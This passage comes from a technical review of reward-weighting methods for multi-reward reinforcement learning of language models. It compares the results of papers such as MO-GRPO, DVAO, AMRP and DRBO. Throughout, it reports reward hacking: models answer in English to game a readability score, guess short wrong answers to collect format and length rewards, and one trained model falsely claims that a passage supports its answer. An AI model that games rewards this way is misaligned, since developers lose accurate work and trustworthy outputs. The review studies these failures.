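| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

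GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. In the Sarashina run, the readability reward had the larger standard deviation throughout, as the theorem would predict. The Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. The judge still preferred the GRPO versions of Sarashina and Qwen to the untrained models, so favoring readability was clearly harmful only where the model switched to English.

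A second set of runs, translating English into Chinese, helps separate the effect of the imbalance from that of the loophole. The readability score was TRank, which works across languages. The untrained Llama model's output was not in Chinese for 14.7% of the test sentences, and GRPO training increased this to 68.7%. Ichihara and colleagues then closed the loophole by adding a large penalty for text that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese.

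| Training (Llama) | Not Chinese, original reward | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to untrained, original reward | Preferred to untrained, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

With the penalty in place, GRPO still concentrated on readability because that reward varied more than accuracy did. But the gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO in the judge's preferences shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the harm had come from the flaw in the readability reward.

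### Giving every reward the same spread

MO-GRPO's remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before adding:

Aᴹᴼ = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ)

Under MO-GRPO, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the result. It therefore avoids the problem that loss-based rules have with reward models, whose scores have no natural zero.

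Standardising is a form of adaptive weighting, since it multiplies each reward by 1/σᵢ and σᵢ changes during training. A reward's weight rises as the responses' scores on it become more uniform. If 15 out of 16 responses meet a length limit, the one that misses it gets a standardised length score of −3.9. So an easy reward that the model has almost mastered keeps its full influence on the update whenever a few responses in the group still fail.

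MO-GRPO's scores were stable when Ichihara and colleagues changed the number of responses per group. With GRPO, going from two responses to six raised Sarashina's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. With MO-GRPO, both scores stayed within 0.01. Fixed scaling factors also prevented the hacking. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. The results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group, although the right scale varied between types of text.

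A further test paired a learned reward model, which tends to prefer long answers, with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the reward model's score from the untrained Qwen model's 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward, which could not exceed 1, from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting rewards of equal importance. MO-GRPO did avoid exploiting the reward model, but mainly because training changed very little.

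The paper lists as a limitation that equal weights can cause trouble when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable. A later test found a setting in which MO-GRPO fails (see the view that one objective needs outright priority). *GDPO* (2026) also standardises each reward separately, then rescales the combined advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. It reports better results than GRPO on both format and correctness when models learn to call software tools.

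### Weighting by learning progress

Explicit rules for focusing training where progress is fastest come from curriculum learning, which chooses the order in which a network sees its tasks. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves and colleagues (2017) chose tasks with a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. The algorithm's reward for choosing a task was the amount the network learned from it, measured by how fast either the network's predictions improved or its complexity grew.

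*A bandit approach to curriculum generation for automatic speech recognition* (2021) describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks a task, trains the network on a batch from it, and computes the prediction gain, which is the loss before the update minus the loss after it. The algorithm rescales the gain to between −1 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of past gains, and updates its estimate of how worthwhile the task is. Another version measures the loss after the update on a fresh batch from the same task, because a network can improve on the examples it has just seen without getting better at the task.

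This is a fast-favouring rule like uncertainty weighting, which uses a weight of 1/loss, but it responds to recent improvement rather than to low loss. *DRBO*, covered under the view that adaptive weights protect the lagging objective, has a variant that uses improvement in rewards. Weighting tasks by their progress is sensible when losses are computed against true labels, because it avoids spending training time on tasks that the network has already mastered or cannot yet learn.

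*Automated Curriculum Learning for Turn-level Spoken Language Understanding with Weak Supervision* (2019) replaced the gain in loss with a gain in reward, which makes the method vulnerable to gameable scores. In the earlier example, where brevity rose much faster than correctness, a rule that rewards progress would give brevity much more weight. Using a fresh batch would not correct this, because the model's short guesses earn the brevity reward on new problems too.

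The rule should favor brevity less once that reward approaches its maximum of 1 and has no room left to improve. A reward model's score has no maximum, so the rule can favor it indefinitely if an exploit keeps raising it. Even when a reward has a maximum, the correction can come too late, because a model that has learned to guess in nine tokens may rarely produce the worked solutions that training would need to reinforce.

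Choosing tasks also differs from weighting rewards. A curriculum that picks the wrong task mainly wastes training time, but when several rewards score the same response, too much weight on one can change how the model answers every prompt.

### Weighting by spread: DVAO

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, do the opposite of MO-GRPO and give more weight to rewards with a larger spread. They argue that high variance within a group indicates a stronger learning signal and low variance indicates noise. Their method standardises each reward, as MO-GRPO does, then combines the results with the weights

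w̃ₖ = wₖσₖ / Σₗ wₗσₗ

where wₖ is the developer's chosen weight and σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to one prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the spread is greatest when half the responses succeed. Suppose the two chosen weights are equal. The rule then gives the following shares to prompts with these success rates:

| Success rate on brevity | Success rate on correctness | Share for brevity | Share for correctness |
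|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The weight shifts to the brevity reward while the model is learning to be brief, then away once nearly all responses are short. On a prompt that the model never solves, the brevity reward gets all the weight. The rule therefore appears to favour the easy reward for part of training, and always on the hardest problems.

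These shares overstate what DVAO changes, however. Standardising divides each reward by σₖ, and the new weight multiplies it by σₖ again, so the two operations cancel:

A(DVAO) = Σₖ wₖ(rₖ − mean of rₖ) / Σₗ wₗσₗ

The numerator is the same as in GRPO on the weighted sum and only the denominator differs, so within a prompt DVAO balances the rewards exactly as ordinary GRPO does. In the earlier group of four responses, GRPO gave the correct long answer and both wrong short ones +0.58, while DVAO gives all three +0.27. DVAO takes a smaller step here, but it still reinforces guessing as much as solving the problem.

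The new denominator is never smaller than GRPO's, and it is larger unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. DVAO therefore shrinks updates on prompts where the rewards conflict. It does not shrink them where only one reward varies, so a prompt with no correct answers still produces a full-sized update toward brevity. Compared with GRPO, this shifts some influence from mixed groups to groups where only the easy reward varies.

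In spite of this, the reported results are good. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with a reward for correctness and another for staying within a length limit. These are averages over five sets of test problems:

| Training | 4B model: correct | 4B model: within limit | 8B model: correct | 8B model: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
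| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Rewards standardised separately | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

DVAO did better than the other two-reward methods on correctness while keeping almost every answer within the length limit. With the 8B model, it still solved about 5 percentage points fewer problems than training on correctness alone did. Jiang and colleagues attribute its success to variance-based balancing, which they say stops the easier length reward from overwhelming accuracy. The algebra does not support that explanation for the balance within a prompt, and smaller, steadier updates are a more likely cause.

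The length reward also created less incentive for gaming than the brevity reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Before training, both models met the length limit at least 90% of the time, and average responses grew from about 800 tokens during training. The model could therefore earn the length reward while still working through the problems.

The GDPO rows look like the collapse that the pessimistic view predicts. Nearly every answer met the length limit, but accuracy fell to about half the untrained level. Yet GDPO gives the rewards the same relative influence as separate standardising, because it differs only in multiplying all the advantages in a batch by a common factor. If both methods ran as described, the difference of 25 to 31 percentage points must come from the size of the updates or some other part of training, rather than from the weights alone. The table also has no error bars.

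The easy reward helped in Jiang and colleagues' other experiment, on calling software tools. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness alone raised its accuracy only from 36.1% to 36.6%. Adding an equally weighted format reward raised accuracy to 51.0%, and DVAO reached 56.7%. Training on an easy reward is worthwhile if the skill it teaches helps the model earn the harder one.

### Weighting by gradients

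De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, used an early scheme of this kind to train language models to write in two or three styles at once, such as negative but not toxic. Each style had a discriminator, a learned classifier that estimates whether a text has the style. De Langis and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which discriminator should have priority. They weighted each one by the normalised size of the gradient of its cross-entropy loss toward the desired style, then added the weighted outputs.

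A large gradient here can mean that the text still lacks a style, not necessarily that the style is easy. If p is the probability that a two-way classifier assigns to the desired style, the gradient of its loss with respect to its raw output has size 1 − p. Weighting by that gradient would give a style at p = 0.3 seven times the weight of one at p = 0.9. De Langis and colleagues found that dynamic weighting controlled style better than fixed weights and maintained linguistic quality, so in at least one case gradient weighting of gameable scorers did not produce an obvious collapse.

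Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use the gradients of the model being trained. One of their two methods leaves the developer's weights alone and scales the whole reward up when a training step reaches a new best trade-off. The other changes the weights themselves:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · Σₖ∇Jₖ

Here Jᵢ is the average value of reward i, η is the learning rate, and μ controls how strongly the weights respond. After each update, the rule rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

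Lu and colleagues derive the rule by finding the weights that would most improve the sum of all the objectives at the next step. For a small step along the weighted gradient, the total improvement is approximately η Σᵢ wᵢIᵢ, so the largest gain comes from putting weight on objectives with a high Iᵢ. Adding a penalty for moving far from the current weights gives the gradual exponential update above.

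Iᵢ has two components. The first is the squared length of the objective's own gradient, which is large when the objective has a strong immediate signal. The second measures how much improving this objective also improves the others. If two objectives are unrelated and their gradients have lengths 3 and 1, their values of I are 9 and 1, and the rule moves weight to the steeper one. In theory, this is close to what the pessimistic view describes.

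In practice, the rule took weight away from an objective that was quick to master, contrary to this view. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, starting with equal weights. The weight on conciseness quickly fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. In separate runs on a single reward, conciseness stopped improving at about step 165 and clarity only after step 240.

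Lu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty, since accuracy needs sustained effort and conciseness does not. The overlap between gradients may matter just as much. They found that a model trained only on accuracy and one trained only on clarity stayed similar to each other, while a model trained only on conciseness diverged from both. Suppose the accuracy and clarity gradients both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the conciseness gradient has length 1.2 and is orthogonal to both. Accuracy and clarity then each have I = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while conciseness has I = 1.2² = 1.44. Conciseness loses weight despite having the largest gradient, because the other two objectives reinforce each other.

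Lower weight did not harm conciseness in the final results, where each figure is an average over the best trade-offs found during training:

| Training method | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal, fixed | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| | Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal, fixed | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| | Gradient-based | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
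| RLOO | Equal, fixed | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| | Gradient-based | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

REINFORCE and RLOO are alternative reinforcement learning algorithms. Responses became shorter with all three, and accuracy was the same or better.

The update uses a learning rate that declines during training, so early signals have the most influence on the final weights. This should have favoured a reward that rises quickly, such as conciseness, but the weight on conciseness still fell. This result is strong evidence against the claim that adaptive weights always favour the reward that is easiest to raise.

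Lu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that the rule can protect a valid reward from an exploitable one. Their clarity reward used words such as "first" and "second" to detect explicit reasoning steps, and a model can insert such words without explaining anything more clearly. The rule kept more weight on clarity than on conciseness, and they measured clarity with the same check they used in training. A gameable reward can thus keep its weight if its gradient happens to agree with a valid reward's.

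The objectives were also fairly compatible. When Lu and colleagues tried Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy consistently fell as responses became shorter, and their method was less effective. Protecting the harder objective would matter most in that kind of conflict, but they give no weight curves for those models. All three rewards were rules that gave 0 or 1, so the experiment also does not test a learned reward model whose score can keep rising.

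### Are the easy rewards the exploitable ones?

The pessimistic view depends on a link between how quickly a reward rises and how poorly it represents what developers want. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that generate images from text. The paper proposes that weak reward models are more prone to reward hacking than strong ones. Weak here means less accurate at predicting which images people prefer, which is a measure of validity.

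Ba and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of human preferences. CLIP and ICT mainly score how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. HP and ICT predicted people's choices 88.5% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for CLIP. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on all four rewards. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspected sample images for damage. If it found any, it removed the reward model that seemed responsible and returned training to an earlier checkpoint.

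At step 200 the inspector found oversaturated colours and vertical stripes and removed HPS, one of the two weak reward models. At step 600 it found pixelated textures and removed CLIP, the other weak one. Training continued to step 800 with ICT and HP and showed no further sign of collapse.

The same paper's results also give a rough measure of how easy each reward is to raise. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on each reward model alone and counted how often its images scored higher than the original generator's on that reward. They did the same for a generator trained on all four rewards with equal weights.

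| Reward model | Predicts human preference | Own score higher after training on it alone | Own score higher after training on the equal sum | Removed in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 88.5% | 90.3% | 52.1% | No |
| ICT | 87.6% | 57.0% | 51.1% | No |
| HPS | 72.9% | 88.3% | 83.0% | Step 200 |
| CLIP | 60.3% | 52.6% | 47.4% | Step 600 |

Ease and validity did not always go together. HP was both the most valid reward model and the easiest to raise, and CLIP was the least valid and the hardest. But HPS was easy to raise despite its low validity, and ICT was highly valid but hard to raise. Whether a reward model was removed corresponds to its validity. Ease may have affected the timing, since HPS failed 400 steps before CLIP. The measure of ease is imperfect, because it counts how often a score rose and not how quickly, and because Ba and colleagues report the best checkpoint from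 each comparison run.

The equal sum is good evidence that training concentrates on one reward. HPS improved on 83.0% of images, while the other three stayed close to 50%. Changing the ratio of weights to 4 : 4 : 1 : 1 in favour of ICT and HP reduced the HPS figure only to 79.9% and raised HP's to 57.2%. How easy a reward is to raise cannot alone explain this, because HP rose just as readily when it was the only reward. HP's scores may have been on too small a scale. In images generated at step 300, they varied by less than 0.001 within a prompt, while HPS scores varied by about 0.01. But ICT had the largest spread of the four and still barely changed. Spread is a less direct guide here than under GRPO, because the generator is trained on the reward models' gradients instead of on comparisons between sampled outputs.

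Four reward models and one main run are not much evidence for a general rule. If the inspector had removed two of the four at random, it would have picked the two weakest one time in six. It also had hints, because its instructions described the typical damage from each reward model and said that ICT's was the mildest. However, it agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Ba and colleagues' appendix calls the link between weakness and hacking an assumption, although their main text says the experiments confirm it.

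The closest thing to a controlled test compares training with and without the inspector, before a later stage that uses only the surviving reward models. With the inspector, 14.9% of images beat the original generator's on all four scores, compared with 7.4% without it, and 4.3% did worse on all four, compared with 7.2%. Training with the inspector involved both removing reward models and restoring checkpoints, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

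Ba and colleagues also looked for a statistical warning that could replace human inspection. For one prompt, human experts dated the damage caused by HPS to step 200. The average HPS score was already drifting down, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.253 at step 200 and 0.245 at step 300. A measure of the change in each reward's distribution jumped at step 200, but it did so for all four rewards at once. These statistics did not identify HPS as the cause, so a weighting rule that used them would have had no clear basis for reducing its weight.

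## The view that adaptive weights protect the objective that lags

Several teams blame such collapses on weights that stay fixed while the easy rewards approach their maximum. They propose a slow-favouring rule, which shifts weight from nearly complete rewards to lagging ones. GradNorm does this with losses, and AMRP, DRBO and SAW do it with rewards. In the clearest test, AMRP avoided a collapse in accuracy that occurred under fixed equal weights. However, the lagging reward in that test was a valid check of mathematics answers, and none of these rules verifies that a lagging reward deserves more weight.

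### A total reward that rose while accuracy fell

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The accuracy and format rewards were each 0 or 1. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, then fell linearly to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped. With equal weights of 1, the maximum total reward was 3.

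Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers that met both requirements soon dominated training.

Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, profile aliasing, responses with different scores get the same total, as a wrong short answer and a correct long one did earlier. If scores are written as [accuracy, format, length], then [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] all add up to 1. In the second stage, shortcut lock-in, short wrong answers fill the groups, so few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce and the model has little chance to recover.

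The token limit probably explains why training favors wrong answers. Aliasing alone does not, because [1, 1, 1] earns 3 and [0, 1, 1] earns only 2. A response that runs out of room gets no length reward, leaves its tags unclosed and usually has no final answer. Suppose a full attempt finishes in time with probability q and is then right 90% of the time, while a quick guess always finishes and is right 10% of the time. The attempt earns 2.9q on average and the guess earns 2.1, so guessing is the better strategy on problems hard enough that q falls below 72%.

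### AMRP's three gates

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, or AMRP, recalculates the weights during training from running averages. For each reward i it tracks the mean μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ, and the change in the mean since the previous step, Δᵢ. From these it computes three factors, which the paper calls gates:

- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ)), where μ̄ is the average of all the means. It is large for a reward that scores below the others.
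- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. It is large for a reward whose scores vary a lot relative to their mean.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−k_pΔᵢ). It is large for a reward that is falling and small for one that is rising.

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), keeps the first and third gates positive. The settings k_s, λ and k_p control how strongly each gate responds. The weight is the product of the gates, rescaled so that the K weights average 1:

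wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

At step 40, the accuracy score is 0.09 and the format and length scores are about 0.94 each. With the settings used for mathematics (λ = 1, k_s = k_p = 5), the shortfall gate is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others. If all three rewards behave like pass/fail checks, the volatility gate is about 4.1 for accuracy and 1.25 for the others. If no mean has changed recently, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the others get 0.065 each. With these weights, a full attempt in the guessing example would have a higher expected reward than guessing if it finished in time on more than 15% of tries, instead of 72%.

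The progress gate has much less effect. In the mathematics runs, the running average moves a tenth of the way toward each new batch's score, so a batch that scores 0.2 above the average gives Δ = 0.02 and lowers the gate by 7%. The other two gates overlap. Both respond mainly to a low score, because the relative spread of a pass/fail reward is √((1 − p)/p), which depends only on the success rate p.

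GRPO's normalisation cancels AMRP's small weights on format and length in any group with no correct answer, just as it does with fixed weights. But AMRP can keep the model from reaching a state where most groups have no correct answer.

### DRBO's two variants

The main adaptive methods that Yuan and colleagues compare with AMRP come from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, short for Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization. Its stated purpose is to relieve a bottleneck effect, in which the weakest metric limits the whole model. It first standardises each reward using the mean and standard deviation of 200 sampled scores. Every few steps it then computes a statistic x for each reward, in one of two ways:

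- The "inverse" variant sets x to the running average of the standardised reward, plus 1. It makes the weight proportional to 1/x, so rewards with lower averages get more weight.
- The "delta" variant sets x to the latest change in that running average and converts the values into weights with a softmax, so rewards that have just risen get more weight.

Yuan and colleagues describe the inverse variant as favouring metrics with low scores and the delta variant as favouring metrics that have recently improved, which matches the formulas. Chen and colleagues present both variants as ways to help weak metrics, and say that delta favours metrics with more potential to improve. But the delta formula measures past improvement, so it favours metrics that are improving quickly, as rules from curriculum learning do.

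In the inverse variant, "low" means low on the standardised scale. If the 200 samples come from the start of training, every reward begins near zero on that scale, whatever its raw score. The rule then gives more weight to the reward that has gained least since the start, much as GradNorm does. In the earlier example, brevity rises from 0.05 to 0.60, a gain of 2.5 times its initial standard deviation, while correctness rises from 0.14 to 0.18, a gain of 0.12 times its own. At those latest values, the inverse rule would give correctness about 3.2 times the weight of brevity.

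Both variants also add a bonus to x before setting the weights. At each step, DRBO picks one metric at random, with probability equal to its weight, and counts how often it has picked each one. The bonus is √(2 ln t / count), where t is the total number of picks. Metrics with fewer picks get a larger bonus, which Chen and colleagues say prevents training from overlooking them. But in the inverse variant a larger x means a smaller weight, so the bonus reduces the weight of rarely picked metrics.

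In the delta variant, the bonus can outweigh the improvement it is meant to supplement. After 100 picks, the bonus for a metric picked 40 times is 0.088 larger than for one picked 60 times. A reward half a standard deviation above its running average raises that average by only 0.005. The delta rule as printed therefore depends increasingly on the pick counts as training goes on. Yuan and colleagues call both variants single-statistic rules, so the versions they tested may have left out the bonus.

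These are the average scores over all metrics from the original paper. ASQA and ELI5 are question-answering tasks that require citations, and Shopping MMLU covers eight types of online-shopping task.

| Task and model | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse (low scores) | Delta (recent improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Llama-2-7B | 44.46 | 46.11 | 47.11 | 47.56 |
| ASQA, Llama-3-8B | 43.62 | 48.71 | 49.15 | 47.68 |
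| ELI5, Llama-2-7B | 28.07 | 32.58 | 31.65 | 32.62 |
| ELI5, Llama-3-8B | 35.32 | 36.46 | 36.92 | 36.84 |
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.92 | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.19 | 38.93 | 39.52 | 38.20 |
| Shopping, Llama-3-8B | 48.27 | 45.88 | 51.58 | 48.29 |

The inverse variant was the best of the three training methods in five of the seven rows. On the citation tasks, most of the gain came from training itself, and adaptive weights never beat equal weights by more than 1.5 points. The largest benefit was on shopping tasks with Llama-3-8B, where equal weights lowered the average and the inverse variant raised it.

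The weakest metrics often did not benefit. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score for picking out named entities in customers' queries started at 11.39 and fell to 9.42 under the inverse variant. Training on that task alone raised it to 29.28, so it had plenty of room to improve. On Llama-3.2-1B, the lowest-scoring task was extracting phrases from text, and its score fell from 13.50 to 8.18.

Chen and colleagues checked for reward hacking by inspecting a few examples and found them reassuring. Another of their examples is less reassuring. Asked for the botanical name of "lady finger", the trained model named an orchid, *Caladenia catenata*, and said that each of the three supplied passages supported this, although the third describes a different species. The untrained model had also cited all three passages, but the trained model added a specific false claim about the third.

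### AMRP's results on mathematics

Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of competition-style problems and averaged the results. All figures are out of 100.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
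| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Fixed equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, and AMRP was the only method that ended with higher accuracy than the untrained model. AMRP also had the lowest combined score of the four trained models because it did worse on the other two rewards, although Yuan and colleagues say it gives the best balance between rewards. That trade-off is good if accuracy matters more than the other objectives, but AMRP has no way to determine whether it does.

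The second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, did not collapse. Fixed equal weights raised its accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, with format and length both at 97.80. The DRBO variants reached an accuracy of 16.01 and 16.38, and AMRP reached 18.60. Equal weights therefore do not always damage the harder objective, even with the same three rewards. The Qwen model started with fairly good accuracy, so it had much more to lose.

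None of the paper's tables includes a model trained on accuracy alone, so AMRP's 60.72 may be close to what the model could have achieved without the other rewards, or well below it. The comparison matters because, in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate when trained on correctness alone than with any method that combined two rewards. Yuan and colleagues did test one unequal fixed ratio, which weighted accuracy twice as heavily as each of the other rewards and reached 45.92.

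### How much of the gain could be chance

The main results come from single training runs, and the paper's other experiments give some idea of how much such runs vary. In one, Yuan and colleagues started AMRP with the 2 : 1 : 1 ratio in favour of accuracy instead of equal weights. The rule was otherwise the same, and AMRP replaced these weights after the first step. Average accuracy was still 3.3 points lower than in the standard run (57.39 compared with 60.72).

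Removing one gate at a time produced differences of about the same size. Accuracy was 57.04 without the shortfall gate, 56.25 without the volatility gate and 57.12 without the progress gate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three gates contribute, which may be right, but single runs cannot establish it. The progress gate changes the weights only slightly, yet removing it cut accuracy on AIME, a set of 30 hard problems, from 31.98 to 22.81, a difference of fewer than three problems.

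The headline result comes from the best of the 12 combinations of settings in the paper. Their scores range from 54.45 to 60.72 and average 57.7, about 2 points above the untrained model. All 12 beat both DRBO variants and fixed equal weights by a clear margin. The evidence that AMRP prevented the collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the model better at mathematics than the untrained model.

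### The order of the methods changes

In Yuan and colleagues' other tests, the slow-favouring DRBO variant does neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the fast-favouring one, so direction is not all that matters. They repeated the mathematics experiment with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplified. They also used GRPO to train two models to answer questions with citations.

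| Test | Fixed equal weights | DRBO, inverse | DRBO, delta | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy, GRPO | 37.53 | 43.52 | 51.15 | 60.72 |
| Mathematics accuracy, GDPO | 52.54 | 42.96 | 51.37 | 57.24 |
| Mathematics accuracy, PPO | 54.34 | 55.67 | 49.57 | 57.79 |
| Correctness and citations, Qwen3-4B | 51.03 | 57.58 | 44.80 | 59.13 |
| Correctness and citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.21 | 66.10 | 47.88 | 75.56 |

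On mathematics with GRPO and GDPO, the variant that favours recent improvement beat the one that favours low scores. The order reversed with PPO and on both citation tests. AMRP came first every time, although it shifts the weights in the same direction as the inverse variant.

Differences in strength may explain part of this, since a rule can shift weight in the right direction but by too little to overcome the incentive to guess. If Yuan and colleagues kept the rewards between 0 and 1 and left out the bonus, the inverse variant's x would lie between 1 and 2, so no reward could get more than twice another's weight. At the scores from step 40, AMRP gives accuracy 44 times the weight of format.

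A higher weight also doesn't guarantee progress. With PPO and the inverse variant, the format score dropped from 25.58 before training to 2.40 at the end, although the rule should have given format more weight as its score fell. A higher weight has little effect when almost no response earns a reward for it to multiply.

With fixed equal weights, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy by 15 points, and switching to PPO raised it by nearly 17. AMRP's advantage over fixed equal weights was 23.2 points with GRPO, but only 4.7 with GDPO and 3.5 with PPO, not much more than the variation between similar runs. AMRP also scored lower with GDPO than with GRPO, although Yuan and colleagues describe AMRP and GDPO as complementary.

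### When the training reward also marks the test

In the mathematics tests, reference answers show whether accuracy really improved. The other tests give weaker evidence because they use the same scorers as training. For open-ended requests, the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, which Yuan and colleagues also used to score the trained models on new requests.

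On that scale, Qwen3-4B rose from 57.91 to 78.92 with fixed equal weights and to 79.50 with AMRP. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 77.75 to 81.01 and 81.55, respectively. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small differences between the weighting methods to the close correlation between the three scores. If the models had learned to exploit ArmoRM during training, the same exploit would have raised their test scores too, so AMRP's slightly higher reward does not show that its answers are better.

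The citation results have a similar problem. On ASQA, the correctness reward checks whether reference answers appear in the response. On ELI5, a learned model judges whether the response supports a set of reference claims. Another learned model checks the citations on both tasks. AMRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's ELI5 correctness score from 21.67 to 65.33, while fixed equal weights lowered it to 14.83. With Qwen3-4B, AMRP raised the same score only from 22.17 to 23.50. The Llama model may have learned to give much more complete answers, or it may have learned what the judging model accepts. Either would raise the score, and the paper reports no human ratings that could distinguish them.

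Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that although AMRP corrects imbalances between rewards, it does not validate the rewards themselves, and biases in a reward model can still affect training.

### Spread relative to the mean

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for moving weight away from nearly complete rewards. It argues that once almost every response scores well on an objective, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Summing the rewards adds that noise to the total, and standardising each reward separately amplifies it. In one of the paper's examples, standardising turns fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly complete reward into advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward the model is still learning.

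Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), makes each weight proportional to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. AMRP's volatility gate uses the same ratio. The DVAO method of Jiang and colleagues uses the standard deviation alone, and the two measures can lead to very different weights:

| Success rate on a pass/fail reward | Variance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
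|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

When one reward has a 90% success rate and another has 10%, DVAO weights them equally, while SAW gives the second nine times the weight of the first. For pass/fail rewards, SAW is a slow-favouring rule because it gives more weight to lower success rates. In the example with brevity at 0.60 and correctness at 0.18, SAW gives correctness 72% of the weight, compared with 44% under DVAO.

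The effect on training is smaller when SAW multiplies the raw rewards before GRPO adds them. A reward's influence on the sum also depends on its standard deviation, as in the analysis of MO-GRPO. Multiplying SAW's weight σ/μ by σ gives σ²/μ, which for a pass/fail reward is its failure rate, 1 − p. Each reward's influence is roughly proportional to this rate, so correctness has about twice the influence of brevity in this example (0.82 against 0.40).

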